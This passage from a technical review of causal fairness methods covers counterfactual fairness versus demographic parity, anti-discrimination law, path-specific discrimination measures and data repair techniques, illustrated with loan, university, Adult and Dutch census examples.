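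Income in the loan example raises the same difficulty. Zhang and colleagues accept the income path because a low income is a reasonable ground for refusing a loan, and they explain the gap by saying that some racial groups "tend to be under-paid". But if employers underpay people because of their race, a bank that relies on income passes that discrimination on. The best defence of using income is that the lower income is real, whatever its cause, and a borrower who can't repay ends up worse off. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, takes this worry seriously but points out that it assumes the borrower bears most of the cost of a failed loan. Public funds or tax incentives for banks could spread the risk.

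The main question is who should answer for an injustice that happened before the decision. Bothmann and colleagues say a society has to negotiate this, and more data won't resolve it. In *Causal Humility*, Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) separate such disagreements from uncertainty about the arrows in the causal graph, which better data or expertise can sometimes reduce. They propose that auditors publish a "causal card" listing the assumptions behind each finding.

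Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026), in *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, would make lenders publish their causal graph, with its allowed and disallowed paths, before they use a model. Otherwise a lender could wait for a complaint and then declare whichever path explains the gap legitimate. Two experts independently labelled the graph for their study. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, they scored 0.81 on which arrows exist and 0.74 on which are allowed, though with only two experts the difference between these scores means little.

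The labels had a clearer effect in their simulated loan data. In one version, gender influenced approval only through debt and credit score, and a model approved 32.1% of men and 25.5% of women. Kareem and Çeliktaş had labelled both routes admissible, so their measure of harm was zero. Counterfactual fairness with no attributes treated as admissible gave 0.06, above their limit of 0.05.

One set of labels may not be enough for a whole dataset. In *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (2026), a model generates applicants' education, then their employment, then their salary. Education is an outcome at one step and a cause at the next, so the analyst specifies which influences are legitimate for each variable separately. An analyst might accept education's effect on salary but reject gender's effect on education.

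### Does counterfactual fairness reduce to demographic parity?

The scoring rule above, which treats everyone as a member of $c^+$, gives both groups an average of 70%, so it satisfies demographic parity as well as counterfactual fairness. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that the two principles are basically equivalent. If they are right, analysts could compare the groups' rates without a causal model.

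They first argue that every counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity. This is true in a simple graph, where predictions depend only on background terms that have the same distribution in both groups, so the predictions also have the same distribution. Silva accepts the claim only for such graphs. Suppose members of $c^+$ are older on average, for reasons other than an effect of race, and a bank predicts repayment from age alone. Changing a person's race would not change their prediction, but the average prediction would still differ between the groups.

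The converse is more contentious. Rosenblatt and Witter start with any predictor that satisfies demographic parity and define the person's background term as its prediction, $u = \hat{y}$. Their new predictor returns $u$, which is by definition unaffected by the protected attribute, so the new predictor is counterfactually fair.

Silva objects that calling a number a background term does not make it a real cause. He gives a counterexample in which a test score $x$ follows a normal distribution in each group $c$, with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and the predictor is

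$$\hat{y} = \frac{x - \mu_c}{\sigma_c}$$

This prediction has the same distribution in both groups, so demographic parity holds. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the score a person gets in one group and the score they would have got in the other. Someone whose prediction is $\hat{y}$ would have had, in the other group, a prediction with mean $\rho\hat{y}$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. If $\rho$ is 0.5, a person two standard deviations above their group's mean would on average have been only one standard deviation above the other group's mean. The prediction is certain to stay the same only if $\rho$ is 1, and no experiment can measure $\rho$, because nobody can take the test as a member of both groups.

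The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that their result depends on choosing the causal model themselves, and that demographic parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness once the model is specified. But Silva's argument is stronger, because a causal model is supposed to describe how the world works, and a proof that lets us invent one can't show that a real decision is fair to an individual.

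Rosenblatt and Witter also found that two simple methods for equalising the groups' distributions beat three existing algorithms for counterfactual fairness on several datasets. Their version of one of these algorithms just deleted the protected attributes, which Silva calls the opposite of what Kusner and colleagues intended.

Some papers still treat the equivalence of counterfactual fairness and demographic parity as settled, including *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025). *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) has a narrower result. Its method infers a hidden trait from each person's record and assumes that all other chance influences would be drawn afresh if the person belonged to the other group. Counterfactual fairness then amounts to demographic parity among people with the same trait. Unequal rates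 across groups are evidence against counterfactual fairness when the causal graph is simple and has no hidden common causes, but equal rates are not evidence for it.

### Direct and indirect discrimination in law

Direct discrimination, which American lawyers call disparate treatment, corresponds roughly to the arrow from the protected attribute to the decision. EU law, as quoted in *Exposing the Probabilistic Causal Structure of Discrimination* (2015), defines indirect discrimination as an "apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice" that puts people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage. The American counterpart is disparate impact.

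*PopResume* (2026), a study of AI systems that screen CVs, explains that under Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act, an employer faced with evidence of disparate impact can defend the disparity by showing that it comes from job-related criteria consistent with business necessity. This defence closely resembles a claim that an attribute is admissible. EU law likewise allows a neutral rule with a legitimate aim if the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. Bothmann and colleagues argue that many current laws require the removal of every effect of a protected attribute, but these defences fit conditional fairness better.

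Legal and technical definitions of unfairness still match only loosely. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, argue that European courts decide whom to compare and what counts as a justification based on context, and not always consistently. They recommend giving courts statistics on how groups fare once legitimate factors are held constant, and leaving the verdict to judges. Weerts, Xenidis and Tarissan (2023), in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law*, add that the moral assumptions behind both fairness metrics and legal reasoning often go unstated.

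In another paper, *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell divide fairness metrics by how they treat past injustice. A model that reproduces its training labels perfectly will satisfy any bias-preserving metric, such as equal error rates. For example, a model that copied every decision in the loan records would make no errors in either group, but it would still approve 70% of one and 44% of the other. The same model can fail a bias-transforming metric such as demographic parity. Wachter and her co-authors think bias-transforming metrics fit the aims of EU law better, because the law is meant to reduce existing inequality. Causal repair has the same purpose, since it corrects the recorded decisions.

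### Tolerance thresholds

Zhang and colleagues report discrimination when an unfair effect exceeds 5 percentage points, a figure they attribute to Britain's 1975 law on sex discrimination. The Act's test was whether the proportion of women who could meet a requirement was "considerably smaller" than that of men, and it gave no number. Kareem and Çeliktaş also use 0.05, but for a different quantity, the share of applicants whose decision would change.

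The 80% rule comes from 1978 US federal hiring guidelines, which generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The bank fails this standard because 44% is 63% of 70%. If it gave everyone the 10-point bonus, the ratio would be 54 to 70, or 77%, and the bank would still fail. If good postcodes also became as common in $c^-$ as in $c^+$, the ratio would reach 89% and the bank would pass without any change to the income path.

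The two thresholds can give opposite results. Approval rates of 4% and 8% differ by only 4 points, but the lower rate is half the higher, which fails the 80% rule. The 80% rule also uses the whole gap, whatever its causes, so it can't replace a judgement about which causal paths are unfair.

### Correcting data under EU and US law

The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to check their training data for bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination and to take measures against it, but it doesn't prescribe a fairness principle. High-risk systems include many used for credit scoring, hiring and university admissions. Amendments that came into force in July 2026 postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the law firm Orrick explains in its *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

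The amendments also affect whether an analyst may use the protected attribute. European privacy law strictly protects special categories of data, which include ethnicity, religion and health but not sex. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a new Article 4a lets providers of high-risk systems process special-category data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must show that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough, restrict reuse, keep the data secure and delete them once they have corrected the bias. A bank could therefore use applicants' ethnicity to repair its records, but it could not rely on Article 4a to keep that column for other purposes.

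In April 2025, President Trump ordered US federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. Congress had written disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and the order did not repeal that statute or take away individuals' right to sue under it.

The same 1991 legislation creates a problem for some repairs because it forbids employers to adjust employment test scores, or use different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Moving each applicant's test score to the same percentile of another group is such an adjustment. The ban doesn't mention training data, so an employer that repairs only old records is in a different legal position from one that also converts new applicants' scores.

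## Measuring discrimination along causal paths

After judging which causal paths are unfair, the analyst has to measure how much discrimination occurs along each one. *Achieving Non-Discrimination in Data Release* uses two invented universities to show that comparing overall rates isn't enough.

The first university admits 37% of the women and 47% of the men, but the gap disappears among applicants to the same subject. (Zhang and colleagues print 46% for the men in their text, but their table implies 47%.)

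The second university admits 43% of each sex, but there is a gap in every subgroup:

| Subject | Score | Women admitted | Men admitted | Men minus women, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | Low | 30% of 450 | 36% of 150 | 6 |
| Computer science | High | 50% of 300 | 40% of 100 | −10 |
| Electrical engineering | Low | 40% of 600 | 45% of 200 | 5 |
| Electrical engineering | High | 60% of 300 | 50% of 100 | −10 |

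Zhang and colleagues see clear discrimination against women with low scores. The gaps at high scores could be reverse discrimination, or tokenism, in which the university rejects some strong men to refute a claim of bias against women.

### Block sets

To find valid comparisons, Zhang and colleagues delete the arrow from the protected attribute to the outcome and look for a set of variables that d-separates the two in the remaining graph. They call it a block set if it contains no descendant of the outcome. If outcome rates still differ between protected groups among people with the same block set values, the difference must come through the deleted arrow, because every other path is blocked. Descendants would make the comparison invalid because they carry information about the decision. Among students who enrolled, for example, no admission gap could appear, because the university admitted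 all of them.

In the university graph, an arrow runs from gender to subject, and gender, subject and score each have an arrow to admission. The block sets are subject alone and subject together with score. Score alone is not a block set because it leaves the path through subject open. In the loan example, the only block set is postcode together with income, and the gap is 10 points in all four subgroups.

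The outcome's parents other than the protected attribute always form a block set, which we can call $Q$. Write $\Delta$ for the gap within a subgroup. Checking $Q$ is enough because, for any block set $B$,

$$\Delta_b = \sum_{q'} P(q' \mid b)\,\Delta_q$$

where $q'$ runs over the values of the parents that are not in $B$. The gap in a broad group is thus a weighted average of the gaps in the narrow groups inside it. At the second university, 60% of computer science applicants of each sex have low scores, so the gap for the whole subject is $0.6(6) + 0.4(-10) = -0.4$ points. An average can't be larger than the largest number in it, so if every gap within $Q$ is below the threshold, every gap within any other block set is too.

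### Formulas for direct and indirect effects

Subgroup gaps measure only direct discrimination. In *A Causal Framework for Discovering and Removing Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, Zhang and colleagues measure both kinds as path-specific effects. A path-specific effect is the change in the outcome's probability when the protected attribute changes from $c^-$ to $c^+$ along the chosen paths and stays at $c^-$ along all the others.

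For the direct effect, only the outcome's own table receives the new value:

$$SE_{\text{direct}} = \sum_{q} P(y \mid c^+, q)\,P(q \mid c^-) - P(y \mid c^-)$$

This is the expected change in approvals for applicants from $c^-$ if the bank believed they belonged to $c^+$. In the loan example, it equals $0.3 + 0.2(0.4) + 0.4(0.4) - 0.44 = 0.10$.

For the effect through postcode, only the postcode table receives the new value:

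$$SE_{\text{postcode}} = \sum_{z,i} P(y \mid c^-, z, i)\,P(z \mid c^+)\,P(i \mid c^-) - P(y \mid c^-)$$

The result is $0.2 + 0.2(0.8) + 0.4(0.4) - 0.44 = 0.08$. Changing the income table instead gives $0.2 + 0.2(0.4) + 0.4(0.6) - 0.44 = 0.08$. The three effects add up to the total of 0.26. Zhang and colleagues also compute each effect with $c^+$ and $c^-$ swapped to detect discrimination against either group.

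The direct effect is an average of the subgroup gaps, weighted by how common each subgroup is in $c^-$. Because gaps in opposite directions can cancel, the direct effect can miss discrimination that the subgroup test finds, so an auditor should compute both. At the second university, for example, the direct effect is −0.2 points, although every subgroup has a gap of at least 5 points.

### Why the parts need not add up

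The effects in the loan example add up to the gap because the bank's rule is a simple sum. Suppose the bank replaces its 10-point bonus for everyone in $c^+$ with a 20-point bonus for high earners in $c^+$. The approval rate in $c^+$ rises to 72%, and the gap grows to 28 points. The direct effect is now 8 points, because only 40% of applicants from $c^-$ have a high income and could benefit from the bonus. The effects through postcode and income are still 8 points each, so the three effects total 24 points. The other 4 points arise from the combination of $c^+$ having more high earners and the bank giving those high earners a bonus.

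The direct effect is different when measured from the other group, $c^+$. If the bank stopped giving the bonus, approvals in $c^+$ would fall from 72% to 60%, a direct effect of 12 points. This figure is more useful for planning a repair to the bank's rule, because it is how much the gap would shrink.

### Recanting witnesses

Some indirect effects are impossible to compute from data, even with unlimited records and a correct graph. Suppose race affects income only through postcode, which affects the jobs people can reach. In both groups, 70% of people with a good postcode and 20% of those with a poor one have a high income. The shares of high earners in the two groups are still 60% and 40%. The bank ignores race and approves 70% of applicants who have a good postcode, a high income or both, and 20% of the rest. An analyst accepts the bank's direct use of postcode but wants to measure the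 path from race through postcode and income to the loan.

Postcode must then have two values for the same person. The postcode that an applicant from $c^-$ would have had in $c^+$ determines their income, while the bank sees their real one. Such a variable is a recanting witness, a concept that Zhang and colleagues take from Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005). It occurs whenever a chosen path passes through a variable that also leads to the outcome along a path that was not chosen. The graph looks like a kite, with a single line into the witness and two routes out of it that meet at the outcome.

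In the example, the effect depends on the share $p$ of applicants from $c^-$ who have a poor postcode but would have had a good one in $c^+$. A good postcode would raise their chance of a high income by 50 percentage points, and a high income would raise their chance of approval by 50 points, so the effect is $0.25p$. Good postcodes are 40 points more common in $c^+$, so $p$ is at least 0.4, and it is at most 0.6, the share of $c^-$ with a poor postcode. The effect therefore lies between 10 and 15 points, but no records could show where in that range it falls. It is 10 points if the same random number determines a person's postcode under both $c^-$ and $c^+$, and 12 if the two postcodes are independent.

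Zhang and colleagues compute an upper and a lower bound by assuming the best and the worst case for the variables behind the witness. Here, each applicant is given the income that most helps, or most hurts, their application at their real postcode. Approvals in $c^-$ would be 70% in the best case and 40% in the worst, against an actual 46%, so the bounds are −6 and 24 points. Their algorithm reports indirect discrimination if the lower bound exceeds the threshold, none if the upper bound is below it in both directions, and "unknown" otherwise. It would return "unknown" here, even though every possible value is at least twice the 5-point threshold.

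To avoid such wide bounds, the analyst can measure both routes through postcode together, which removes the kite and gives 16 points, but this includes the route the analyst considers fair. Alternatively, the analyst can compute tighter bounds, as Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) do by simulation for categorical data in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*. For each plausible causal graph, they repeatedly draw background variables and equations that fit the records, and calculate the effect each time. The spread of results gives an interval that approaches the narrowest valid one as the number of records grows. The method also allows for hidden common causes.

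The direct effect never has a recanting witness, because no variable lies between the protected attribute and the outcome on that path.

### Discrimination in Adult and the Dutch census

Zhang and colleagues first applied the subgroup test to Adult, with sex as the protected attribute and high income as the outcome. They reduced every column to two values. In their graph, all nine remaining columns were parents of income, so there were 512 possible subgroups, and 376 of them contained people. The gap between men and women ranged from −85 to 67 points. Men did better by more than 5 points in 90 subgroups, and women did better by more than 5 points in 49. The mean gap was 0.4 points, with a standard deviation of 12.9.

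Much of this spread could be chance. In a subgroup of ten men and ten women, each with a 25% chance of a high income, the shares of men and women with high incomes would differ by 10 points or more about 79% of the time. With 1,000 of each sex, they would differ by more than 5 points only about 1% of the time.

By a rough calculation, chance alone would account for about a third of the variance Zhang and colleagues found. The calculation assumes 48,842 people in 376 subgroups, each half female and with a quarter of its members on high incomes, which gives a standard deviation of about 7.6 points, weighted by subgroup size. Subgroups with few members of one sex would add noise, while subgroups with hardly any high earners would reduce it. The figure of 48,842 records in Adult comes from later papers. The paper itself counts 65,123, but the difference is exactly the size of Adult's test file,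 so its count probably includes that file twice.

Zhang and colleagues offer a relaxed criterion for such cases. It requires the gap to be smaller than a threshold $\tau$ with probability at least $\alpha$ across the subgroups. They don't know the distribution of the gaps, so they use Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution. With mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, a dataset passes if

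$$1 - \frac{\sigma^2 + \mu^2}{\tau^2} \geq \alpha$$

Even with a threshold of 15 points, the inequality guarantees a probability of only 26% for Adult. The criterion doesn't separate noise from real differences in treatment, because $\sigma$ includes both. To pass with a threshold of 5 points and a probability of 95%, the standard deviation would have to be about 1.1 points or less, which Adult would probably exceed even if nobody had discriminated.

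The Dutch census of 2001 gives a much clearer result. The outcome is a well-paid occupation, and apart from sex, its only parents in the graph are education and age. These two divide the 60,421 people into 12 subgroups, averaging about 5,000 each. Men did better in all 12, by 6.2 to 43.5 points, with a mean of 22.2. Chance is unlikely to explain these gaps, but a mistake in the graph could. If PC missed a cause of occupation that differs between the sexes, its influence would count as direct discrimination.

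The path-specific effects in Zhang and colleagues' later paper are consistent with this. In the Dutch census, the direct effect of sex was 22.0 points, and the effect through marital status, which they treated as a proxy, was 0.1 points. In the Adult dataset, the direct effect was 2.5 points and the effect through marital status was 17.5 points. Part of the 17.5 points may reflect who was in the sample rather than an effect of sex on marriage, because the dataset contains about eight times as many husbands as wives.

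Zhang and colleagues then treated each of five other Adult columns as the proxy. Each choice created a kite, so they could only calculate bounds:

| Proxy attribute | Lower bound, points | Upper bound, points |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −11.4 | 36.1 |
| Working hours | −2.7 | 7.2 |
| Occupation | −6.9 | 3.9 |
| Type of employer | −1.4 | 1.6 |
| Relationship | −8.6 | 1.5 |

They conclude that there is no indirect discrimination through the last three and leave the first two undecided. For occupation and relationship, the bounds rule out a disadvantage of more than 5 points to women but not to men. The range for education is too wide to be of much use.

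### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

The formulas so far assume that nothing in the graph influences the protected attribute or shares a cause with it. Suppose that 60% of applicants in $c^+$ are over 40, compared with 40% in $c^-$, and that race does not cause this difference. Suppose also that the original bank raises the approval rate for applicants over 40 by a further 10 points. Approval rates rise to 76% and 48%, and the gap grows from 26 to 28 points. The extra 2 points are spurious, meaning they come from a correlation between race and age, not from an effect of race.

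Lu Zhang and colleagues deal with this by comparing people who have the same values of the common causes, and averaging the results over the population. This keeps the spurious part out of the measured effects, but those effects no longer account for the whole gap. In 2018, Junzhe Zhang and Elias Bareinboim proposed a decomposition that includes it, which Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, extended. Write $y_{c^+}$ for the outcome a person would have had as a member of $c^+$, and $M_{c^-}$ for the values their mediators would have had in $c^-$. The decomposition is:

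$$\begin{aligned}
P(y \mid c^+) - P(y \mid c^-) ={}& \underbrace{P(y_{c^+,\,M_{c^-}} \mid c^-) - P(y_{c^-} \mid c^-)}_{\text{direct}} \\
&+ \underbrace{P(y_{c^+} \mid c^-) - P(y_{c^+,\,M_{c^-}} \mid c^-)}_{\text{indirect}} \\
&+ \underbrace{P(y_{c^+} \mid c^+) - P(y_{c^+} \mid c^-)}_{\text{spurious}}
\end{aligned}$$

The gap in loan rates between $c^-$ and $c^+$ can be split into three effects. Of the real applicants from $c^-$, 48% get a loan. If the bank treated them as members of $c^+$, 58% would, so the direct effect is 10 points. If they also had the postcodes and incomes they would have had in $c^+$, 74% would, so the indirect effect is 16 points. Among the real members of $c^+$, who are older, the rate is 76%, so the spurious effect is 2 points.

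Each step begins where the last one ended, so the parts always add up to the gap, even in non-linear models. With the bonus for high earners, the direct effect would be 8 points and the indirect effect 20, because the 4 points that require both differences are counted in the second step. This assignment depends on the order of the steps, so it is not evidence of who is to blame.

Repairing the bank's use of race, postcode and income would leave the 2 spurious points in place. Plečko and Bareinboim argue that spurious effects can still matter legally, because disparate impact concerns differences in outcomes however they arise. Rho and colleagues found a spurious effect in Compas, where being African-American was associated with higher risk scores.

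### Sorting variables into mediators and common causes

Plečko and Bareinboim let the analyst sort the other variables into mediators and common causes instead of drawing a complete graph. The analyst must also assume that no hidden variable connects these groups with each other, the protected attribute or the outcome. But the result can depend heavily on the sorting. Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting*, present software that calculates the decomposition and has a language model write up the findings. They ran the calculation on Adult with two different sets of variables.

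In the first run, education was a common cause and working hours a mediator. Women were about 19 points more likely than men to have a low income, and about 16 of those points were direct. In the second run, relationship and native country were common causes, and hours and occupation were mediators. The gap was about 17 points, but 97% of it was spurious, almost all through relationship, and the direct effect was close to zero. Berarducci and colleagues conclude from the second run that there was no substantial discrimination.

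Neither run supports a firm conclusion. "Direct" means every route that doesn't pass through a listed mediator, so the 16 points include any effect through occupation or marriage. In the second run, relationship is a poor choice of common cause, because a person's sex is determined before they marry. The column's values include husband and wife, so it largely reveals the sex of married people. The formula compares women and men with the same relationship value, but almost no women are listed as husbands to compare with the men who are. Zhang and colleagues treated marital status, a closely related column, as a mediator and attributed 17.5 points of indirect discrimination to it.

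A search algorithm can also change which variables are sorted as mediators. In *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms*, Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of gender on death among 299 heart failure patients, using both an expert's causal graph and one found by the FCI algorithm. All but one of the mediators in the expert's graph became common causes in FCI's. The estimated direct effect changed from −6.9 to 3.2 points, and the indirect effect from −4.5 to 5.0. The sample is too small to establish the sign of either effect, since both estimates had standard deviations above 39 points under the expert's graph.

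### Discrimination that averages hide

In an example from Plečko and Bareinboim, a start-up discriminates against women among younger applicants and against men among older ones, by 20 points in each group. Half the applicants are young, so the average direct effect is zero. The effect is 3.6 points among female applicants, because they tend to be younger, and 20 points among young applicants.

They therefore recommend measuring effects in narrower groups. This can also help an employer's defence. In another of their examples, a company disadvantages women by 9.2 points on average, but not among the most highly educated applicants, whom it says it mainly wants to hire. A court would still have to decide whether that is the right group to examine, since the other women did face discrimination. Narrow groups can also be too small for reliable estimates, as many subgroups in Adult were.

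An effect in a narrow group, even if perfectly measured, is still an average over its members. If that average is zero, membership of $c^+$ may make no difference to anyone or help as many people as it harms. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) addresses this problem for interventions in general, not for protected attributes. No data show what would have happened to the same person both with and without the intervention, so the paper can only give bounds on the share of people harmed through direct and indirect paths.

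## Replacing the unfair mechanism in a causal model

After measuring the unfair effects, an analyst can remove them by replacing the outcome's probability table and leaving the other tables unchanged. In the loan example, applicants' races, postcodes and incomes stay the same, and only the bank's lending rule changes.

Suppose the analyst wants to remove the direct effect of race and the effect through postcode but accepts the effect through income. Good postcodes remain more common in $c^+$ because the postcode table stays the same, so the new rule has to leave out postcode as well as race. It can still add 40 points for a high income. But race and postcode could together add as much as 30 points to the basic 20% under the old rule, and the analyst has to decide what replaces them.

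The analyst could give everyone the average of those additions. Half the applicants received 10 points for race and 60% received 20 points for a good postcode, so the average applicant received 17 points. The analyst could instead give everyone the average for $c^+$ (26 points) or for $c^-$ (8 points).

| Lending rule | Low earners approved | High earners approved | $c^+$ approved | $c^-$ approved | All approved |
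|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 35% | 79% | 70% | 44% | 57% |
| Average | 37% | 77% | 61% | 53% | 57% |
| Everyone as $c^+$ | 46% | 86% | 70% | 62% | 66% |
| Everyone as $c^-$ | 28% | 68% | 52% | 44% | 48% |

The gap is 8 points under each new rule, and all of it comes through income, so all three satisfy the fairness principle equally, but their effects on applicants are very different. Averaging lowers the approval rate in $c^+$ by 9 points and raises it in $c^-$ by 9. Treating everyone as $c^+$ raises the rate in $c^-$ by 18 points and leaves $c^+$ unchanged on average, but the bank has to make nine more loans per 100 applicants. Treating everyone as $c^-$ doesn't raise the rate in $c^-$ on average. If the original injustice was that the bank refused people it should have accepted, treating everyone as $c^+$ corrects it best, provided the bank can afford the extra loans.

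### The quadratic programme

Zhang and colleagues don't choose a level by hand. They look for the new table that changes the data least. In *Causal Modeling-Based Discrimination Discovery and Removal*, Zhang and colleagues write this as an optimisation problem, where $P'$ is the repaired distribution and $\tau$ the tolerance threshold:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise} \quad & \sum_v \big(P'(v) - P(v)\big)^2 \\
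\text{subject to} \quad & SE_{\text{direct}} \le \tau, \quad SE_{\text{proxy}} \le \tau
\end{aligned}$$

The same two limits apply with $c^+$ and $c^-$ swapped, and the new probabilities must be non-negative and add up to one. Only the entries of the outcome's table are unknown. The other factors are constants, so the distance is quadratic in these entries and the path-specific effects are linear. Standard software solves such problems efficiently. A solution always exists, because giving every applicant the same chance of approval makes all the effects zero.

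If there are several racial groups, the analyst must put every comparison into the same programme, since repairing one could undo the repair of another. For a numerical outcome such as loan size, the effects become differences in averages.

The analyst then draws new records from the repaired tables. The tables meet the threshold exactly, but chance can still produce larger gaps in small subgroups of the new data.

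### What the closest solution does to the loan example

With a threshold of 5 points, the programme has the following solution for the loan example.

| Postcode and income | $c^+$ before | $c^+$ after | $c^-$ before | $c^-$ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, high | 90% | 89.9% | 80% | 74.5% |
| Good, low | 50% | 49.5% | 40% | 36.3% |
| Poor, high | 70% | 66.7% | 60% | 63.8% |
| Poor, low | 30% | 18.9% | 20% | 22.6% |

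The direct effect and the effect through postcode both fall to 5 points, as required. But the overall gap only falls from 26 points to 24.4, and members of $c^-$ with good postcodes are worse off than before.

The direct effect is an average, so it can fall even though the preference for $c^+$ among applicants with a good postcode and a high income has grown from 10 points to 15. The distance also increases little when rare kinds of record change, because it squares their probabilities. Only 4% of applicants belong to $c^+$ and have a poor postcode and a low income, and their approval rate falls by 11 points. The limit on the postcode effect restricts only how the bank uses postcode within $c^-$. With the groups swapped, the effect is negative, so it is below the threshold whatever its magnitude.

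An analyst can prevent this by limiting the absolute size of each effect and the gap in every subgroup. The earlier programme in *Achieving Non-Discrimination in Data Release*, which covers only direct discrimination, already limits the subgroup gaps:

$$|P'(y \mid c^+, q) - P'(y \mid c^-, q)| < \tau \quad \text{for every } q$$

Here $q$ stands for the values of the outcome's other parents. In the loan example, among applicants with a good postcode and a high income, this programme would approve 89.5% of those with $c^+$ and 84.5% of those with $c^-$.

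Requiring a rule that depends only on income also prevents the problem, but the income-only rule that best fits the old decisions is not one of the three in the first table. It approves 83% of high earners and 34% of low earners, and the gap between the racial groups is almost 10 points instead of 8. High earners more often belong to $c^+$ and live in good postcodes, so its income effect includes part of the old preference.

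### Flipping decisions in the original records

Zhang and colleagues also describe a simpler repair that keeps the original records and changes some of the decisions. In each subgroup where the approval rate for $c^+$ exceeds that for $c^-$ by more than the threshold $\tau$, the repair turns randomly chosen refusals of $c^-$ members into approvals. If the gap is $\Delta$ and the subgroup has $n$ members of $c^-$, the number of changes is $n(|\Delta| - \tau)$, rounded up. Where the rate for $c^-$ is higher by more than $\tau$, the repair turns approvals of $c^-$ members into refusals.

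At the second university from the previous section, only computer science applicants with low scores have a gap of more than 5 points in men's favour. The repair admits five more of the 450 women in that subgroup. But women with high scores are ahead by 10 points in both subjects, so 15 of them lose their places in each subject. The repair treats discrimination in both directions alike but changes only women's decisions, and their admissions fall from 705 to 680 out of 1,650.

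Flipping also can't identify the people the bank wronged. In the loan example, the bank refused 20% of $c^-$ members with a good postcode and a high income, and would have refused 10% if it had treated them as members of $c^+$. Up to half of those refusals may therefore be due to race, but the records don't show which ones. This is a serious problem for someone seeking compensation, though it matters little for a model that learns approval rates.

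The method needs only the outcome's parents, not the whole causal graph. It works less well if the records include consequences of the decision. For instance, flipping a decision could leave a record with an approved loan and no repayments. Sampling from the graph avoids this because it regenerates the consequences from the new decision.

### Results on Adult and the Dutch census

With a threshold of 5 points, the quadratic programme changed 676 records in Adult and flipping changed 790. Randomly shuffling the sex column, which Zhang and colleagues used as a crude comparison, changed 29,836. In the Dutch census, where the direct effect was much larger, the three methods changed 8,776, 8,838 and 31,908 records, respectively. Shuffling is a weak baseline because it destroys every association with sex, including the legitimate ones.

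When the threshold was tightened to 2.5 points, the programme made more changes, 1,046 in Adult and 10,315 in the Dutch census. On the Dutch data, flipping took 0.2 seconds and the programme took 736, but flipping distorted the data more. Its $\chi^2$, which measures how far the counts of each kind of record move, was 8,771, compared with 3,478 for the programme.

Two older methods correct discrimination among people who share the value of a single attribute. Local massaging changes some of the decisions about these people, and local preferential sampling changes how often different records appear. After Zhang and colleagues applied them to each attribute in turn, 97 of the Adult dataset's 376 subgroups still had gaps above the threshold with local massaging, and 108 did with local preferential sampling.

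The later paper also removed indirect discrimination, with marital status as the proxy attribute. For Adult, Zhang and colleagues report these results, where negative numbers indicate a disadvantage to men:

| Method | Direct effect, points | Effect through marital status, points | $\chi^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 2.5 | 17.5 | – |
| Quadratic programme | 1.3 | 4.9 | 10,380 |
| Disparate impact removal | 0.1 | 5.0 | 49,640 |
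| Local massaging | −14.2 | 28.8 | 19,240 |
| Local preferential sampling | −14.2 | 17.4 | 12,920 |

Disparate impact removal alters the non-protected columns until they no longer predict sex, which is why it distorts the data so much. The two local methods created a new direct disadvantage for men and left most or all of the indirect disadvantage for women. In the Dutch census, the programme reduced the direct effect from 22.0 to 4.9 points.

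Zhang and colleagues then trained four kinds of classifier on repaired data and tested them on unrepaired records. For Adult, no effect in the predictions exceeded 5 points, and accuracy fell by at most about one percentage point. For the Dutch census, direct effects of 5.9 to 10.3 points remained. Repairing the training data therefore did not guarantee fair predictions, even when the repair had met its target.

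### Removing links when an effect can't be calculated

If the graph contains a kite, the programme has no exact indirect effect to limit. Zhang and colleagues' first solution is to remove the kite by deleting arrows. They find the parents of the outcome that the witness reaches through a proxy, and delete the arrows from those parents to the outcome.

Cutting an unfair arrow can leave the gap in approval rates unchanged, as the kite in the previous section shows. Race affected income only through postcode, and the analyst objected to the path through income but accepted the bank's direct use of postcode. Cutting the arrow from income to the loan removes the kite. If the analyst then estimates a new lending table from postcode alone, the bank approves 70% of applicants with a good postcode and 30% of the rest. Approval rates remain 62% in $c^+$ and 46% in $c^-$. The bank no longer uses income,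 but postcode now has more weight, and the analyst counts the whole gap as fair.

Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, called this kind of repair "redefining success" because it measures fairness in a graph that the analyst knows to be wrong. They proposed three alternatives: recording the missing information, limiting the effect along a larger set of paths for which it can be calculated, or limiting a bound on the unfair effect. The second works only if the effect along the larger set is at least as big as the unfair effect, which may not be true if some paths favour the disadvantaged group.

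In their journal paper, Zhang and colleagues chose the third option and put the upper bound in the programme's constraints. They proved that the result is never further from the original data than the result of cutting arrows. On the Adult dataset, with education as the proxy, cutting arrows gave a $\chi^2$ of 14,990 and using the bound gave 11,060.

### Nabi and Shpitser's fair world

Nabi and Shpitser also look for the closest fair distribution, which they call a "fair world". They measure closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

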